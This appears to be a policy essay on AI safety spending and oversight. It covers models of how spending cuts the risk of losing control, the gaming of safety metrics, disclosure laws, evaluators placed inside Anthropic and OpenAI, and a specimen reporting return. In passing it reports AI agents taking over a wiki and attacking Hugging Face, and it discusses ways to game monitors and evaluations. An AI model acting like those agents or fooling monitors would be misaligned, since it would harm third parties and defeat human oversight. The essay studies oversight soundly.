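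Jones defends such large amounts by comparison with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He accepts that the comparison has many limitations, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount for COVID-19. But the general conclusion doesn't depend on the pandemic or on concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that the standard cost-benefit analysis governments already use implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Giving weight to future people would strengthen the argument. In Jones's main case, counting a future population as large as today's raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

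### How Gan divides a developer's computing power

Gan instead starts by asking how much safer a developer can become if customers give up a certain amount of AI service, and whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

Gan models an imaginary AI developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The model covers 18 months, during which AI advances from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly all intellectual work. In the model, without extra safety work, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI in that time. None of these numbers is a measurement. The 5% safety share is an assumption, and the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed its own uncertainty. Gan also uses a lower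 figure of 25%.

The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the danger that accumulates over the whole period. At full speed H is 1.39, which gives 75%, and halving it would give 50%. Safety research reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the starting share of 5%, it halves that danger about every eight months. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project's example.

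If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their AI services during the 18 months, their share of computing power can fall from 45% to about 35%, because Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of computing power. Safety's share can then rise from 5% to 14.8%. Because of the diminishing returns in Gan's model, almost tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only about 36%. The table shows the resulting probabilities of catastrophe. In the last column, the developer does most of the extra safety work early, when it can still reduce nearly all the danger ahead.

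| Assumption | Safety at 5% | Safety at 14.8% throughout | Same cost to customers, mostly early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 58% | 51% |
| More productive safety research (a pause lowers 75% to 30%) | 75% | 52% | 43% |
| Less productive safety research (a pause lowers 75% to 50%) | 75% | 63% | 58% |
| Lower risk | 25% | 16% | 14% |
| Much lower risk | 10% | 6% | 5% |

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe doesn't affect whether to take computing power from capability research or from customers, because it scales the danger equally in both cases. The productivity of safety research does matter. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also leaves people exposed to existing models for longer. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking computing power from capability research would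 reduce the danger less than taking the same amount from customers.

The best source of computing power for extra safety work also depends on how computing power is currently divided. Gan calculates that taking it from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere once that research uses more than 64% of the total. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. That conclusion is tentative because not all of the 73% went to research.

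Gan treats the 11.5% sacrifice as a limit that a regulator would choose and doesn't derive it. Larger sacrifices add safety at a diminishing rate. With the best timing and some cuts to capability research, giving up 34.5% of services lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 34%, and giving up 69.1% lowers it to about 21%.

We can use Jones's value of life, $10 million, to judge whether such a sacrifice is worthwhile. In the last row of the table, the best timing lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, which is worth more than $450,000 to each person. Even if AI services became as valuable as the whole American economy is now, losing 11.5% of them for 18 months would cost about $15,000 per person. The sacrifice would still be well worth making if safety research were only a tenth as effective at lowering the risk as Gan assumes, but not if the research achieved nothing.

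### Whether more money would buy more safety

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and there are reasons to fear that the reduction may be small. Bengio and colleagues concede that some problems may need breakthroughs, and that they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. More money also can't produce experienced researchers quickly. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, or more than $260 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the field. Much of a sudden increase that large would go into higher salaries or relabelling existing work, and some of the research would speed up capabilities.

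Bengio and colleagues reply that more research may make progress because many of these problems have received comparatively little of it. This is a persuasive argument for funding the next few projects, since the best ideas in a neglected field may still be untried. It is a weaker argument for spending several per cent of GDP, since a field can also be small because its problems are hard. Jones's formula for how risk falls with spending doesn't establish whether that much spending is justified, because he assumes the formula's shape and has no data from large safety programmes to test it against.

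A funder doesn't have to commit the whole amount at once, though. The AI Futures Project's gradual minimum would reveal something about productivity before companies had spent much. Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product if someone develops it. A government could offer $1 billion for a reliable method of detecting deception in models and keep most of its money if nobody found one. The government would still need a convincing test of whether the method worked.

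If safety research proves unproductive, the danger remains and the case for other measures is stronger. Some of the money could go to defences that don't depend on a research breakthrough, such as stricter checks by companies that sell DNA. Bengio and colleagues add that if making AI safe remains too difficult, extreme governance measures would be needed to stop developers from cutting corners. They want governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections exist.

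## What happens when developers are judged by the figures, and who can check them

Expecting developers to devote one-third of their research budgets or at least 25% of their computing power to safety would turn a measure of safety work into a target. A developer below the target could meet it by doing more safety work or, often more easily, by changing what the figure includes.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

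### Relabelling existing work

The easiest way to raise a figure is to relabel existing work so that it counts. China once gave companies large tax cuts if their R&D spending passed a certain share of sales. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) examined the tax records and estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the R&D that companies reported. Safety research has no official definition, so relabelling other work as safety research would be easier still.

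A recent pledge to invest in AI safety means little without a baseline. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. By the rough estimate from its prospectus, Anthropic already uses at least $270 million of computing power for safety research in half a year. If that research counts towards the pledge, the company could fulfil it in under two years without doing anything new, though there is no evidence that it intends to.

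Outside checks can also be given names that make them sound more rigorous than they are. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had piloted informal evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not yet have the formal arrangements it considered important. A scorecard that credited either company with an audit at the time would have been wrong.

A developer might also try to change how a danger is classified. In a hypothetical example from Kasirzadeh, a company argues for raising the number of deaths required for an event to count as a catastrophe. If the company succeeds, its model falls into a lower risk class and needs weaker safeguards.

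### Moving effort to what counts

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) reported that when Chicago began judging schools by the share of pupils who passed a test, scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. They argued that teachers had concentrated on the pupils with a realistic chance of passing.

Suppose a safety team divides 100 days between testing models before release (t days) and monitoring them afterwards (m days). Neither is much use without the other, so let the protection they provide be

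P = √(tm).

Splitting 100 days evenly between testing and monitoring gives a protection of 50. If a scorecard counts only testing, the team might move to 80 days of testing and 20 of monitoring. The scorecard then shows a 60% improvement, but protection falls to 40.

Yes-or-no questions encourage a similar shift, because the minimum effort that earns a "yes" scores as well as a thorough job. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had commissioned outside testing of its o3 model and named METR among the testers. But METR had complained that it had little time to test o3 compared with earlier models, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Nothing suggests that the survey caused the short testing time. The survey included follow-up questions, and one about how many days testers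 were given would have revealed the difference.

### Withholding bad news

In 2014, inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales had failed to record about one in five of the crimes that people reported to them. Poor supervision explained some of this, but some officers also described pressure over performance figures. Recorded violence rose in the following years, partly because the police were recording it better.

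AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI officials reportedly chose not to disclose their agents' takeover of a German wiki, which may be one example, though the company denies that it was a security incident. In another possible case, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and accused the company of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general (*California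 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Employees may also withhold information without being ordered to. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and frightened staff are poor sources for anyone compiling incident figures.

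### Whether a flawed figure can still help

Defenders of published figures reply that a company may improve because outsiders are watching, even if the figure they watch is imperfect. In the safety team example, an 80–20 split gives as much protection as before if the team's time grows from 100 days to 125. A scorecard that increased the team's time by more than a quarter would therefore improve protection, despite distorting how the team spent that time.

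Evidence from other fields is mixed. In the late 1990s the US government began requiring water suppliers to give their customers annual quality reports, and larger suppliers had to mail them. Bennear and Olmstead studied suppliers in Massachusetts and found in 2008 that the mailing requirement reduced violations of drinking-water rules by 30% to 44%. The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles is weaker. Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%, but Ho and colleagues showed in 2019 that a large salmonella outbreak before the grades began had distorted the comparison. Admissions fell by the same amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

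The water reports drew on laboratory tests that the law already required, so a supplier could not improve its results by renaming a department. Most AI scorecards lack this advantage. The case for publishing figures is therefore better when someone other than the developer can check them. AI scorecards are also too new for anyone to have measured their effect as carefully.

### How far to trust each source

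The table runs from the least trustworthy source to the most trustworthy, although the last two are close.

| Source | Staff | Computing power | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary statement | The company's own claim | The company's own claim | That a policy exists |
| Survey answer | A claim that others also had to make | A claim that others also had to make | That the company says it has a safeguard |
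| Audited account | That the figure matches payroll and a written definition | That the figure matches job logs and invoices | That staff followed the procedure in a sample of cases |
| Regulator's inspection | The same, including records the company would prefer to hide | The same, including unexplained gaps in the logs | Incident records, and tests if the regulator has the experts |
| Evaluator inside the company | What people in a "safety" team do all day | Whether experiments labelled "safety" deserve the label | Whether the safeguard survives an attack |

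A survey is slightly better than a voluntary statement because every company answers the same question, and a false answer is easier to expose than a vague claim. An accountant auditing a company can confirm that it has 119 people who meet its definition of safety staff, but probably can't judge whether their research is any good.

An evaluator who understands the work can check more. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. In two other exercises that METR lists for 2026, people spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and then OpenAI. In both, they found new vulnerabilities that reading the companies' policies would not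 have revealed.

A company cannot simply refuse to let regulators in, as it can with evaluators. That matters a great deal if relations break down. But the Californian suit suggests that a power to demand information may produce little quickly, so a regulator with a subpoena can know less than an evaluator working in the company's offices.

### What the law requires

Current laws mostly require developers to publish policies and report incidents, not to disclose the resources they devote to safety.

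| Law | Policies | Incidents | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and reports on their most capable models | Serious incidents go to the AI Office | The AI Office can ask how much computing power went into training a model |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework | Critical incidents go to the state, usually within 15 days | No figure for safety |
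| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework | Incidents go to the state within 72 hours | No figure for safety |

The EU rules come closest to providing a figure for safety resources. They give officials a figure for the computing power used in training, but no safety figure that could be divided by it. The code commits signatories to giving the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and computing power, but it doesn't set an amount or require companies to publish one.

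Incident reports could yield comparable numbers, but the laws use different definitions and deadlines. California plans to publish anonymized totals, which will help people follow the whole industry but not compare developers. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but these descriptions are hard to compare across companies.

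Bills in the US Congress follow the same pattern. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to explain how they decide to use a new model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A funder could learn a lot from such documents about the risks that worry a developer, but very little about how much it spends on preventing them.

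### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent assessment. By late November they had announced these arrangements:

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
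|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Tests of models' abilities and behaviour | Anthropic pays it and has other business with it |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Talks mainly to pre-approved staff |
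| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Starts with a single training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to the same report.

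OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo Research says OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, complains that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR article reposted by HeadTopics.

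These objections matter more for some questions than others. An evaluator can test whether a monitor works by attacking it, without interviewing anyone, but finding out whether managers ignored warnings requires talking to people the managers did not choose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which at least lets readers see which questions it could not answer.

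More access would not solve everything. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

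Anthropic compares its arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is more accurate about access than about authority, because both AI companies choose their inspectors and decide whether they may stay, which banks do not.

None of these assignments involves measuring the share of staff or computing power that goes to safety. METR would be well placed to do so at Anthropic, where it could check the estimate that safety used 6% of research computing power in one week. To compare companies, one evaluator would have to ask them all the same questions. METR took a step in that direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it covered the risk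 from their internal agents, not the companies' spending.

### Confidentiality and cost

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything about computing power and training, because rivals could use the information. The worry is reasonable for exact amounts. If a company said it spent $600 million on computing power for safety, or 5% of its total, anyone could work out that the total was $12 billion. Publishing only the percentage would avoid this. So would a delay, because a year-old figure is of little use to rivals when computing power grows as fast as it has at OpenAI.

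Fist and colleagues consider such concerns manageable for most information about AI research, since the leading companies already know most of the industry's technical trends. They still oppose legally requiring companies to publish that information, and would limit compulsory disclosure to how companies manage risk. The share of computing power that goes to safety could reasonably count as information about either research or risk management. A regulator could start by collecting it in confidence and publishing only an industry total.

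Security is a better reason for secrecy than competition. A report that explains how to evade a company's monitoring would help attackers until the company fixed the fault. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. A fixed deadline would give it that time without letting it postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

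Checking developers' safety work costs little compared with what developers spend. In six months, METR raised commitments of about $71 million for all its work, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in half a year. People who can do the checking are scarcer than money, and they need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing a developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. A regulator could instead charge developers a fee and hire the evaluators itself, much as American bank supervisors charge the banks they inspect. It could exempt small developers, since a full audit might cost them more than their entire safety budget.

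### A specimen return

The return below uses invented figures for an imaginary developer. Technical FTEs are those in research or engineering, and an agent-hour is one hour of an AI agent using tools.

| Item and unit | Denominator | Period | Checker | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff: 180 FTEs (15%) | 1,200 technical FTEs | Average over the year | Auditor, from payroll and time records | Rename a team |
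| Computing power for safety research: 5% | All computing power, including customers' use | Quarter | Auditor, from job logs | Label capability experiments as safety |
| Safety projects published: 24 (60%) | 40 projects finished | Year | Evaluator inside the company, from a register of projects | Leave embarrassing projects off the register |
| Agent-hours monitored: 6.44 million (92%) | 7 million agent-hours, internal and external | Year | Regulator, from usage logs | Define some agents' work as something other than tool use |
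| Planted violations caught: 170 (85%) | 200 violations planted in monitored activity | Year | Evaluator inside the company, who plants them | Train the monitors on the planted cases |
| Incidents and near misses: 14 (2 per million agent-hours) | 7 million agent-hours | Year in which they occurred | Regulator, who also takes reports from staff | Narrow the definition, or stop looking |

A developer could game any one of these items, but comparing them can reveal some of the manipulation. If a company relabels a product team as a safety team, its reported safety headcount will rise but its safety computing power probably won't, so an auditor will know to check the headcount.

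The last three items work together in the same way. The monitors cover 92% of activity and catch 85% of the violations planted there, so they should detect about 78% of all violations. If that rate also holds for real incidents, the 14 on record suggest that about 18 occurred. Suppose that next year the developer reports 10 incidents, but its monitors catch only half of the planted violations. With the same coverage, they would detect 46% of all violations, which suggests about 22 incidents, so the real number probably rose even though the published count fell by more than a quarter.

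Two rules would make the return harder to manipulate. A developer that changes a definition should recalculate the previous year's figure under the new definition, so that nobody mistakes the change for progress. Regulators should penalise a developer for hiding incidents, but not for reporting more of them than its rivals.
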